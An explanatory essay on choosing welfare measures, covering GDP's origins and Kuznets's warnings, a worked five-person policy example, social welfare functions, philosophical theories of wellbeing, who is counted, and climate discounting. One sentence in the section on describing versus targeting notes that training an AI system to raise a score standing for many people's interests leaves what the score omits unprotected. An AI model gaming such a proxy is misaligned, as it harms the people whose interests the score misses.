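# Whose Flourishing Should a Society Optimise For? Choosing between Wellbeing Indices, Inequality Measures and Welfare Functions

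## The choices inside a measure of social welfare

A welfare measure is any number or ranking that people use to judge how well a society is doing. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, is the best known. Some governments publish their citizens' average satisfaction with life, and the United Nations publishes an index that combines income with schooling and life expectancy. The same country can do well on one measure and badly on another, and a government that uses one measure to choose policies will sometimes pick the policy that scores lowest on another.

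The disagreements usually come from earlier decisions, and seldom from arithmetic. Those decisions concern whose lives count, what makes those lives go well, and when a gain to one person makes up for a loss to someone else. They belong to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or interests into one collective judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. GDP is much younger, and the economist who did most to build its forerunner warned from the start against using it as a measure of welfare.

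### What GDP measures, and how it came to stand for progress

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces within its borders in a year. Counting only final goods avoids double counting. When a dairy buys cream to make butter, for example, the price of the butter already includes the value of the cream. One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending: household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Dividing by the population gives GDP per person, the usual shorthand for a country's standard of living.

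The statistic came out of the Great Depression. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette had the US Senate order a report on national income. He thought more federal spending would help end the slump, but nobody had the figures to determine where the money should go, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis recounts in *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The government borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Kuznets had full charge of the work and was responsible for the final estimates and text, according to the acknowledgements in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

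Kuznets estimated national income, a measure similar to GDP that subtracts the materials and equipment used up in production. *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), a short summary of the findings, reported that the income paid out to individuals fell by 40 per cent in three years. Income produced, which also includes the savings and losses of businesses, fell by 53 per cent. Prices had fallen too, so the purchasing power of what people received fell by closer to 25 per cent. These totals do not show how unevenly the losses were spread. In the basic industries where Kuznets could separate wages from salaries, wages fell by 60 per cent and salaries by 41 per cent, while income from property across the whole economy fell by 30 per cent.

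The new figures were useful for managing an economy. *GDP*, by Policy Research in Macroeconomics, gives a simple example. If output has fallen by £100 billion and each extra pound of public spending raises output by £2.50 (about what John Maynard Keynes estimated for the United States), the government needs to spend an extra £40 billion to recover the loss. Without national accounts, it could guess that some stimulus was necessary, but not how much.

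War then changed what the total included. In 1937 Kuznets wanted estimates that left out "dis-service", starting with spending on armaments. According to the economist Diane Coyle, quoted in the blog post *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, this failed because the president would soon want a measure of the country's capacity to produce, and did not want rearmament to show up as a fall in output. The first official estimates of gross national product, which Milton Gilbert prepared at the Department of Commerce during the war, counted all government purchases, including weapons. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012) follows in detail the dispute between Kuznets and Gilbert over what a nation's final product is. Gross national product counts what a country's nationals own, wherever it is made. Only in 1991 did the United States switch to GDP, which counts what is made inside the border.

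After 1945 national accounts spread with the rebuilding of Europe and the long boom that followed. Johnston (2026), in *Beyond GDP*, argues that an accident of design favoured GDP. The first comprehensive international rulebook, the United Nations' *A System of National Accounts* (1968), covered production in great detail but neglected household income altogether, so the most readily available figure was one for output. GDP also had support from a respectable theory. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, had defined economic welfare as the part of welfare that can be related to money, and had paired it with national income. On that view, a larger national income suggests greater economic welfare. Nearly every country also publishes GDP, most of them quarterly and by much the same rules. Together, these advantages help explain why GDP came to be used as more than a measure of output.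 *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, says it had become a proxy for how well a society is doing overall.

### Kuznets's warning

In the opening chapter of the 1934 Senate report, Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He gave two main reasons. A total does not show who receives the income, and economic welfare depends on that. It also does not show what he called the reverse side of income, which is how hard and unpleasant it was to earn. For example, two countries with equal incomes are not equally well off if people in one of them work twelve hours a day underground.

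The chapter also listed mistakes readers were already making. They took a 30 per cent fall in national income to mean a 30 per cent fall in welfare, and they supposed that a country with twice the income of another was twice as well off. Kuznets thought both inferences held only with a host of "ifs". For instance, the estimates left out unpaid work that people do for their own families and illegal trades such as bootlegging. If a parent takes a job and pays someone else to mind the children, measured national income rises, although the children get the same care as before.

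Kuznets (1946) argues in *Problems of Interpretation* that nobody can compute national income without first deciding what an economy is for. If its purpose is to increase its own capacity, the bread a steelworker eats is fuel, like the coal in the furnace, and the statistician should subtract it. If its purpose is to satisfy people's wants, the bread is part of the final product and the statistician should count it in full. In a major war, one might add the provision of weapons as a further purpose, which would raise the total. Kuznets defended the satisfaction of wants as the only sound choice in the long run, but saw that even this leaves awkward cases. Bus fares to work, for example, are classed as consumption, yet most people who pay them would call them a cost of earning a living.

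Production figures already contain a judgement about ends, but that judgement is too narrow for GDP to measure welfare well. GDP values goods at what buyers pay for them, so it leaves out things without a price, such as clean air and the pleasure of a free afternoon. When a logging company fells an old forest, GDP includes the timber but doesn't subtract the loss of the forest.

National accountants know this. Harper (2025), the manager of the latest revision of the international rules, states in the slides *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* that GDP is not wellbeing. Johnston's remedy is to find a figure within the accounts that is closer to what households live on. The 2025 rules now recommend such a figure, disposable income plus the value of the schooling, health care and other services that people get free or nearly free. This addresses the problem that some output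 never reaches households, but the figure is still a total, so Kuznets's complaint about distribution applies to it as much as to GDP.

### Five people and two policies

A society of five people, A to E, illustrates that complaint. The table gives their yearly incomes in thousands. The government can leave things as they are or adopt one of two policies, Growth or Transfer.

| Person | Today | Growth | Transfer |
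|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 100 | 140 | 76 |
| Mean | 40 | 50 | 38 |

Growth adds 10 to D's income and 40 to E's, and leaves the other three incomes unchanged. Judged by income alone, Growth is a Pareto improvement on Today, meaning that it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Transfer takes 24 from E and gives A, B and C a total of 14. The other 10 is lost, as might happen if the tax discouraged some work or the scheme cost money to run.

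Mean income, which stands in for GDP per person here, ranks Growth first with 50, Today second with 40 and Transfer last with 38. But Growth would have the same mean of 50 if all the extra money had gone to A. Growth and Transfer also conflict, because A, B and C are together 14 better off under Transfer, while D and E are together 74 better off under Growth. Mean income subtracts the 14 from the 74 and so ranks Growth higher.

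### Describing, aiming and setting limits

Whether that is good enough depends partly on what the government wants the number for. It may only want a description, as the Senate did in 1932, or it may want a target to push as high as possible. In the memoir *Simon S. Kuznets*, Fogel records that Kuznets later used national income accounting for the latter purpose, to set production targets for the military and civilian sectors during the Second World War.

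A measure that leaves things out can still be useful for describing a society, but the same gaps can make it a bad target. Suppose that A and B each look after an elderly parent without pay. If they swap parents and pay each other the same wage, measured income rises, though nobody receives more care. A footnote can deal with this small error in a description, but the error gives an official whose career depends on the growth figure an easy way to succeed. The same danger arises when developers train an AI system to raise a score that represents the interests of many people, since nothing in such training protects what the score leaves out.

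A measure can also set a limit on other aims. The government might decide to raise mean income as much as possible, provided that nobody has to live on less than 15. That rules out Today and Growth, because A has only 10 in each, and leaves Transfer, the policy with the lowest mean. If the condition is instead that nobody may lose income, Transfer is ruled out and Growth wins. A limit requires less of a measure than a target does, because the measure only has to show which side of a line each person is on. The result then depends mostly on where the line is. With a floor of 19 instead of 15, none of the three options would pass.

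### The social welfare function

Economists have a general way of writing down what the government is choosing. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the wellbeing levels of all the persons counted into one ranking of social states, where a state is a full account of how things stand for everyone. In symbols it is

W(u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ)

Here u₁ is the wellbeing of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on up to uₙ for the last. One state ranks above another if its W is higher. The formula is useful because it has almost no content until someone specifies its parts, and each part requires a decision that a finished index tends to hide.

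Anyone using the formula has to choose what u measures. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and income is at best a rough sign of that. Other candidates are life satisfaction and a list of goods such as health and friendship. Under any of these choices, something that does not change anybody's u, such as a broken promise that harms no one, cannot affect the ranking.

Another choice is n, the number of individuals counted, which is five in the example. A real government must decide whether to count foreigners and people not yet born, and perhaps animals. GDP's scope is geographic, since it covers production inside the border, whoever owns it.

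W may add up the u's, which is the utilitarian rule, or it may give more weight to people who have less. At the extreme, it may depend only on the worst off. Mean income is the special case in which u is income and W is the plain average.

Before W can combine the u's, someone must decide whether they can be compared, and explaining that choice requires a few terms. An ordinal scale gives only the order of levels. If D cares only about D's own income, the numbers 1, 2, 1 for Today, Growth and Transfer carry the same ordinal information as 7, 900, 7: D does best under Growth and equally well under the other two. A cardinal scale, like a thermometer's, also gives the relative size of differences. With one, we can say that a rise from 10 to 18 does A twice as much good as some smaller rise would.

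Neither kind of scale is enough for adding up different people's wellbeing. Suppose that Transfer raises A by 3 points on A's own cardinal scale and lowers E by 2 points on E's, so the sum rises by 1. If E's scale is redrawn with ten times as many points for the same range of lives, like switching from centimetres to millimetres, E's loss becomes 20 points and the sum falls by 17, though Transfer affects both people exactly as before. To add their scores, the government needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's level of wellbeing, or gain in it, is larger than another's.

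Many economists have been reluctant to make such judgements. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions if it uses only each person's separate ordinal ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information than those rankings provide.

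A government that measures welfare by mean income still makes an interpersonal comparison. A thousand is the same amount of money for everyone, but using the average as a measure of welfare involves the rather bold assumption that a thousand does as much for E, who has 100 thousand, as for A, who has 10 thousand.

Choosing Growth by mean income therefore depends on one particular set of answers. The government could instead ask the five how satisfied they are with their lives, or count their health alongside their income. It could use the Gini coefficient, which measures only how unequal the incomes are, or keep the incomes and change W to give A's gains more weight than E's. Which of these changes would move the choice to Transfer, and how much extra weight would A's gains need?

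## Deciding what makes a life go well

Income is only a rough sign of wellbeing, because money is useful only for getting other things. Philosophers who write about wellbeing ask what is good for a person in itself, and not merely as a means.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Each account calls for different evidence of how someone is doing. A hedonist would ask how they feel, a desire theorist would look at what they want and what they get, and an objective list theorist might check whether they can read.

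### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham gave lawmakers a procedure for judging laws in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The lawmaker lists the pleasures and pains a law causes one person, including later ones that follow from the first, and values each by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes. The lawmaker then subtracts the pains from the pleasures, does the same for everyone else affected, and adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every vote or verdict, but he thought a judgement was more exact the closer it came to following this procedure.

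Market prices are a poor substitute for that sum. Bentham observed that people value land by how long the owner will have it, how certain the owner is to get it, and how soon. They ignore the intensity of the pleasure it brings, because that depends on how each owner uses it. Any measure built on prices, including GDP, leaves out intensity for the same reason.

Adding up pleasures also assumes that they are all one sort of thing. Parfit disagreed, because quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have no distinctive feeling in common. He counted both as pleasures because people want these experiences while having them. On that definition, a life can go well without being pleasant in the ordinary sense. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A wellbeing survey based on pain would have given him a very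 low score, even though he was in the state of mind he preferred.

An older complaint is that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates it with a soul waiting to be born, who is offered a choice between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely conscious oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains a million times as much pleasure per day, then by Bentham's arithmetic the two lives are equally good when the oyster's lasts 80 million years, and the oyster's is better if it lasts any longer. Kraut (2024) calls this conclusion "McTaggart's thesis", after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart.

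John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to avoid such conclusions by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity. He held that one pleasure is better than another if nearly everyone who knows both would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. An oyster's pleasures could then never outweigh the better human ones, however long the oyster lived. But if reading Shakespeare is better than basking because it is nobler, and not because it is more pleasant, Mill has accepted a good other than pleasure. Some hedonists prefer to accept that a long enough oyster life would be better than a human one. They can add that nobody can imagine 80 million years, so revulsion at the idea is weak evidence against it.

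### The experience machine

Nozick (1974) made the best-known objection to hedonism in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you do not know that you are there. If only experiences mattered, you would have no reason to refuse to enter. Nozick thought that we would refuse, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He also objected that the machine would confine us to a reality that people have made.

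Most people do refuse, though not always for Nozick's reasons. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) put the case to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the thought experiment, as when people worry that the machine will break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had stipulated that everyone else could plug in too.

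The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man at your door explains that your life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Among participants told nothing about their life outside, 54 per cent chose reality. The share was 50 per cent among those told they would be millionaire artists and 13 per cent among those told they would be in prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13 per cent, without mentioning the prison. That figure comes from 3 students out of 24 and may show little more than a dislike of prison. The other two figures are harder to dismiss, because a large majority should have chosen reality if people cared about it as much as the original refusals suggest.

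De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk. Basil Smith's rival explanation is that people inside the machine may reasonably want to keep the relationships they already have. *Experience machine experiments* sets out to test this explanation.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half of his life on the experience machine. The participants were all students, and 55 per cent of them thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this fairer version neither refutes nor supports hedonism. A near-even split is what one would expect if the question is hard.

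Another way to fix the thought experiment is to ask people to compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one in the real world and one on a machine, rather than choose whether to plug in. Hedonists must call the two lives equally good, but most people intuitively think the real one is better. In a study by the philosopher Richard Rowland, more than 90 per cent of participants favoured the real life, but they couldn't answer that the two were equal. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral approval distorts the comparison, because a real novelist or scientist does some good for others, unlike a person on a machine.

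Roger Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, defends hedonism by imagining a better experience machine, on which many people share one virtual world, make real choices and form real friendships. This machine would provide most of the goods that hedonists are said to neglect. Crisp therefore considers the machine a distraction and thinks critics should argue directly that something besides pleasure is good.

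Nozick later described a case that doesn't involve a machine. Someone is happy, but the friends who praise this person's art mock it in private, and the apparently faithful partner is having affairs. Few parents would wish such a life on a child. Status quo bias can't explain that reaction, though anger at the deceivers might explain part of it. The same problem arises in government. Until people fall ill, a ministry that measures success by their moods gets as much credit for convincing them that the water is safe as for making it safe.

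### Getting what one wants

On a desire theory, the deceived artist is worse off because the artist wanted real admirers and did not get them. This account also suited economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but could observe choices. If people choose what they want, an economist can rank their preferences from what they buy and put a money value on satisfying them. The experience machine still poses a problem for the theory, because 13 of Weijers's 79 students did not choose reality. If some of them truly wanted the machine, a desire theory implies that it would be best for them. Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore doubts the usual view that desire theories escape the objection.

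People also have desires about things outside their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit hearing of it. If every fulfilled desire is a benefit, the cure made Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. An obvious fix is to count only desires about one's own life, but it is difficult to say which desires those are. Parfit considers an exile who will never hear from home. If an avalanche kills one of the exile's children, Parfit says, this is terrible for the child but does not make the exile's life go worse. But if the children's lives fail because of how the exile raised them, the exile's strong desire to be a good parent has also failed. That desire is about the exile's own life, so the restricted theory counts its failure as bad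 for the exile, even though the exile never finds out.

Measuring wellbeing by adding up fulfilled desires causes a further problem. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Going without would soon become very painful, but you have a free supply for life, so you fulfil a powerful desire every day. If more fulfilment means a better life, the injection has improved yours. Parfit would count only global desires, the ones about how one's life goes as a whole, and you would prefer a life without the addiction. Spending data don't show which desires are global, so if D starts buying such a drug, an economist who infers wellbeing from purchases will count each one as a benefit.

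Global desires can still rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised by monks who can remain a monk or leave to become a cook or gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives are like. Many desire theorists therefore look to what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. But John Rawls imagined someone who knows the facts and still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, even though, in Parfit's version, he could be doing important mathematics. Desire theorists can keep their theory if they accept that counting is best for him, but anyone who thinks he is wasting his life already believes that some things are good for people for reasons other than their wanting them.

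### Wants that shrink to fit

Every country has citizens who have learned not to want much. The political theorist Jon Elster called this process sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been poor or subordinate for a long time often take pleasure in small mercies and stop wishing for what seems impossible, so both their happiness and their desires make their lives look better than they are. Sen cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers did, even though widows were a notably deprived group in that society.

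Mill answered the objection that many people drift towards lower pleasures by saying that these may be "the only ones to which they have access", or the only ones they can still enjoy. His test of quality therefore excludes these people's preferences, since only those who still appreciate both higher and lower pleasures may judge.

Desire theorists might reply that A, who never learned to read and doesn't miss it, would want to read if better informed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on a desire theory, a benefit requires a desire that the person actually has. Anyone who says that reading lessons are good for A now, because a better-informed A would want them, is treating literacy as good for A regardless of what A wants, as a list theorist would.

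Adapting to hardship is often healthy. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming is not deceiving herself. The philosopher Serene Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and probably would not have formed in better ones. She also warns outsiders against assuming that deprived people cannot judge their own interests. A woman who accepts a restrictive marriage may value the restrictions, or she may have taken the best option she had. If her expectations are low, that is a reason to ask her more questions and to look at her options, because a single satisfaction score does not reveal them.

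### Lists and human nature

Adaptation does not affect an objective list, because literacy is on it whether or not A misses it. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

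Perfectionists try to explain why some things belong on a list of what is good for people and others do not. They hold that a thing is good for people if it develops or completes human nature. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who argued that the good of any being depends on its characteristic activity. In humans he took that activity to be reasoning, so a good human life consists in reasoning well, which for him meant living virtuously. Philippa Foot holds that humans need the virtues as an oak needs deep roots. Richard Kraut stresses developing and using one's powers, including the powers to feel and to live with others. Thomas Hurka focuses on developing our bodies and our capacities for theoretical and practical reason.

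The hard case for perfectionists is an excellent human being who suffers greatly for it. Somebody who dies in prison for refusing to inform on a neighbour may be an excellent human being, but it does not obviously follow that their life went well for them. Aristotle's argument seems to conflate being a good human being with having a life that goes well for oneself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although his portraits of virtuous lives give the argument some independent support.

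Critics charge that any objective list of what is good for people is élitist. Suppose E's parents made E practise the violin for fifteen years, and E plays superbly but hates every minute. It seems wrong to tell E that playing has made E's life better. Many philosophers accept a condition called resonance, under which something can be good for people only if they have some favourable attitude to it, or would have one if they were rational and informed.

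Parfit's closing suggestion would satisfy this condition. He suggests that what is good for people may be the combination of having things such as knowledge and love and strongly wanting them. Hedonists infer from the seeming worthlessness of knowledge without enjoyment that all the value lies in the enjoyment. Parfit replies that the combination may be worth more than the sum of its parts. On this view, E's playing is worth little to E, and pleasure taken in something that isn't worthwhile is also worth little. But the problem of adaptation returns, because A has no wish to read and so would gain little from being able to.

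The charge of paternalism is easier to answer, at least in theory. Something can be good for a person without anyone being entitled to force it on them. A list of goods can include autonomy, so that compulsion counts as a loss, and a strict liberal can hold a demanding view of the good life while opposing all interference. The reply is weaker once a government adopts a list as its target, because officials then have a reason to raise everyone's score, including those of people who would rather be left alone.

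### Fasting and starving

Sen's capability approach deals with that problem by measuring what people are able to do. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as reading or being well nourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Suppose D is fasting for religious reasons and A has eaten nothing because A has run out of money. Neither is well nourished, and a record of what they ate today would be the same for both. But D could walk into the kitchen and eat, so D has the capability to be well nourished and A lacks it.

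If we count capabilities, D can fast without being classed as deprived. Counting capabilities also captures differences in what people can do with the same income, which comparing incomes misses. If B uses a wheelchair in a town full of steps, B needs more money than a neighbour to get around as easily, so B could do less on an equal income.

Opportunities are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly. A survey can record whether someone ate, but researchers must infer whether that person could have eaten. The inference is fairly safe for the most basic functionings, since few people choose to be illiterate or to go without clean water. That is one reason indices inspired by Sen's work mostly count achievements. The inference is weaker for things people commonly turn down, such as marriage or political office.

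### Who writes the list

Someone must still decide which capabilities count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum offers her list of capabilities as open to revision and leaves each society to work out the details. Sen has refused to endorse any fixed list because he thinks a public should settle its own priorities through open discussion. Nussbaum's method protects people whose interests their neighbours would vote down, but it gives a philosopher a good deal of authority. Sen's method avoids that problem, but people who have adapted to deprivation may not bring up the things they lack.

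Surveys can at least show whether the experts' lists resemble what the public means by flourishing. Burns, Sargent and Crisp (2025), in *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, asked 1,044 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and Malaysia to pick, from about twenty statements, the five that best reflected flourishing. No statement won a majority. "Feeling calm and peaceful" was among the most popular, chosen by between 31 per cent of people in the United Kingdom and 47 per cent in Malaysia. Many also chose feeling that what one does is worthwhile and having people who care. Between 25 and 31 per cent chose generally feeling happy, about the same as chose sleeping well. Answers differed little between the five countries.

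Someone choosing five of the twenty statements at random would pick each one a quarter of the time, so even the favourites were not far ahead of chance. The agreement between countries may therefore reflect similar disagreement within each of them. All participants knew English and had signed up for online surveys, which probably made the national samples more alike. Nearly all the statements were about states of mind, so nobody could choose money, political freedom or religion. The answers suggest that people don't equate flourishing with any single feeling, but they don't show whether people value calm for itself or for the pleasure it brings.

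Experts also disagree about what makes a life go well. Burns and colleagues cite a comparison of four common measures in which 24 to 47 per cent of people counted as flourishing, depending on the measure. Martin Seligman's well-known model has five parts (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment) and leaves out physical health. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) examines a twelve-question score that includes health, along with happiness, purpose, character, relationships and worries about money.

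The choice of questions matters less when people who do well in one part of life tend to do well in the others. Zambelli and colleagues analysed answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between two answers was 0.67 in Hong Kong and 0.22 in Egypt. Habits of answering may account for some of the gap, since people who give similar numbers to every question push the correlation up. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that many more people in Egypt than in Hong Kong do well on one part of the score and badly on another, so leaving a part out would change Egyptians' rankings more.

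### From accounts to measures

Suppose A left school at nine, cannot read and has a bad back that no doctor has treated. A stopped expecting anything else long ago, is close to a large family, is cheerful most days and rates life at 8 out of 10. E is healthy, educated and proud of having built a company, but sleeps badly, worries most of the day, rarely sees friends and also rates life at 8. The table matches each account of wellbeing with the measure that suits it best and shows how A and E would score.

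| Account | Measure it recommends | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Mood sampling: asking people at random moments how they feel | High | Low |
| Desire theory, based on choices | Income or choice data | Low | High |
| Desire theory, based on global desires | Life evaluation from 0 to 10 | High | High |
| Objective lists and perfectionism | Multi-item flourishing scores | Middling | Middling |
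| Capability approach | Counts of deprivation | Badly deprived | Not deprived |

The match between measures and theories is loose in places. Life evaluation is paired with global desires because both rest on a person's view of their life as a whole. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, argues that the theories behind the two are the same. Flourishing scores cover a list of goods but usually rely on self-ratings, so A's modest expectations can raise those scores too. If E's business partner is secretly robbing the company, none of the five measures will reflect the theft until the money runs short, although desire and list theorists think the deception already makes E's life worse.

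Under Growth, A gets nothing and E gets another 40 thousand, which removes no deprivation because E has none. Under Transfer, A gets 8 thousand, perhaps enough to see a doctor about A's back and pay for reading lessons. A government that counts deprivations has a clear reason to prefer Transfer. A government that samples moods has much less reason to, since A is already cheerful and E, who is already anxious, would lose 24 thousand.

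## Deciding who is counted

So far the society has consisted only of A to E. In a real country, statistics can miss people whom nobody meant to leave out. GDP per person divides by the whole population, including babies and prisoners, but wellbeing surveys reach fewer people. For its World Poll, the polling company Gallup (2025) typically interviews 1,000 people in each of more than 150 countries and areas, which together are home to over 98 per cent of the world's adults, defined as people aged 15 or over. The samples cover only civilians who live outside institutions, and they leave out areas too dangerous for interviewers and some thinly populated islands. A country's score therefore includes no answers from children under 15, prisoners or care home residents.

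The adults surveys miss are often the worst off. Household surveys start from a list of homes, so they omit homeless people and nomads by design, and in practice they reach too few people in slums and unstable households. *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (Carr-Hill, 2013) puts the number missing worldwide at 250 million. Rich countries have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Finding and Counting Difficult to Reach Population Groups in the UK* (Carr-Hill, 2018) mentions refugees and irregular migrants who are reluctant to fill in forms, and tower blocks where the lifts don't always work.

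Such gaps can change which policy looks best. If A loses their home and drops out of the survey, measured mean income rises from 40 to 47.5 thousand, although nobody has gained anything. Transfer also looks worse. It lowers the mean by 2 thousand when A is counted and by 4.5 thousand when A is left out, because the survey then records E's loss but not A's gain.

### Citizens and foreigners

Another person, F, earns 5 thousand in a poorer country next door. If F moves in and takes a job at 15 thousand, and no one else's income changes, F's income triples but the mean falls from 40 thousand to about 36 thousand, so a government that tries to raise the national average has a reason to keep F out.

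F can also be affected without moving. Suppose the extra income under Growth comes from a factory upstream of F's farm, and F loses 4 thousand of the 5 thousand to its pollution. Growth is then a Pareto improvement if only A to E are counted, but not if F is counted too. The UN expert group's 2026 report includes indicators of such effects across borders, but mean income, like most national measures, leaves them out.

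Most states do far more for their own poor than for poorer foreigners. One defence is that communities may favour their own members, as families do. Another is that we owe more to people who share our social and working lives. A third, practical defence is that a government taxes its residents, answers to its voters and knows their circumstances better than it knows F's. Cosmopolitans such as Peter Singer and Kwame Anthony Appiah object to limiting concern like this. Nobody chooses where to be born, and a thousand would probably do more for F than for anyone on the other side of the border. Shared lives don't follow borders very closely either, since a migrant without papers who cleans E's office shares more of E's life than most of E's fellow citizens do. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing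 many groups of outsiders.

The two sides may be answering different questions. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* separates the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what someone ought to do. Parents may buy their own child a present without believing that the child's happiness matters more than a stranger's. In the same way, a government could give F full weight when it measures how good Growth is, and then argue that it may still put A to E first. That seems better than giving F no weight, because the measurement still includes F's loss and the government has to defend ignoring it.

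### People who are not yet born

Economists often give future people less weight, and some do so only because those people live later. Discounting for that reason alone is called pure time preference, and its yearly rate is usually written δ. Wellbeing t years from now gets the weight e^(−δt), so at 1 per cent a year a person living 100 years from now has a weight of 0.37. At 3 per cent the weight is 0.05, so curing one headache today counts as much as curing twenty equally bad ones a century from now.

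In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. He had seemed to take a different view in an earlier after-dinner talk to a private society, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) records. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing his own attitude in the talk and the right policy for a nation in the paper.

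Discounting money is a separate matter. If people in the future are richer than we are, an extra thousand will do them less good, and that is a reason to discount it even if their wellbeing counts in full. The standard formula, named after Ramsey, combines the two reasons:

r = δ + εg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. Inequality aversion, ε (which economists usually write as η in this formula), sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. With ε at 1, an extra thousand counts half as much for someone with twice as much to spend. If people get 2 per cent richer each year, an extra thousand therefore counts about 2 per cent less for each year it is delayed, or about 4 per cent less with ε at 2. Pure time preference adds to this rate.

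Small differences in r have large effects over a century. The *Stern Review*, a study of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. The table below gives the rates Greaves reports for each, in per cent a year, and the last column applies them to the same future loss.

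| | δ | ε | g | r | Value today of losing 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | about 6,700 |

Stern would spend up to 37 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Their discount rates differ by 3.6 percentage points, of which only 0.9 comes from pure time preference. The rest arises because Nordhaus assumes that future people will be richer than Stern expects and that gains to richer people count for less.

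Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, nevertheless concentrates on δ, and illustrates the trouble with a near-zero rate by imagining that scientists find a wrinkle in the climate that will cost 0.01 per cent of output every year from 2200, for ever. On the *Stern Review*'s assumptions, it would be worth paying 15 per cent of a year's world consumption today to remove it. Nordhaus calls this absurd, but part of the absurdity comes from supposing that anybody could know, two centuries ahead, about a tiny loss that never ends. Nordhaus (2007) is more exact in the abstract of *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, blaming the near-zero rate combined with a specific utility function.

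Stern uses a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, rather than zero, because humanity might die out. At that rate, the chance that nobody will be alive in a century to benefit is nearly 10 per cent. This is a discount for uncertainty, and in a later paper Stern finds little support for discriminating between people by their date of birth.

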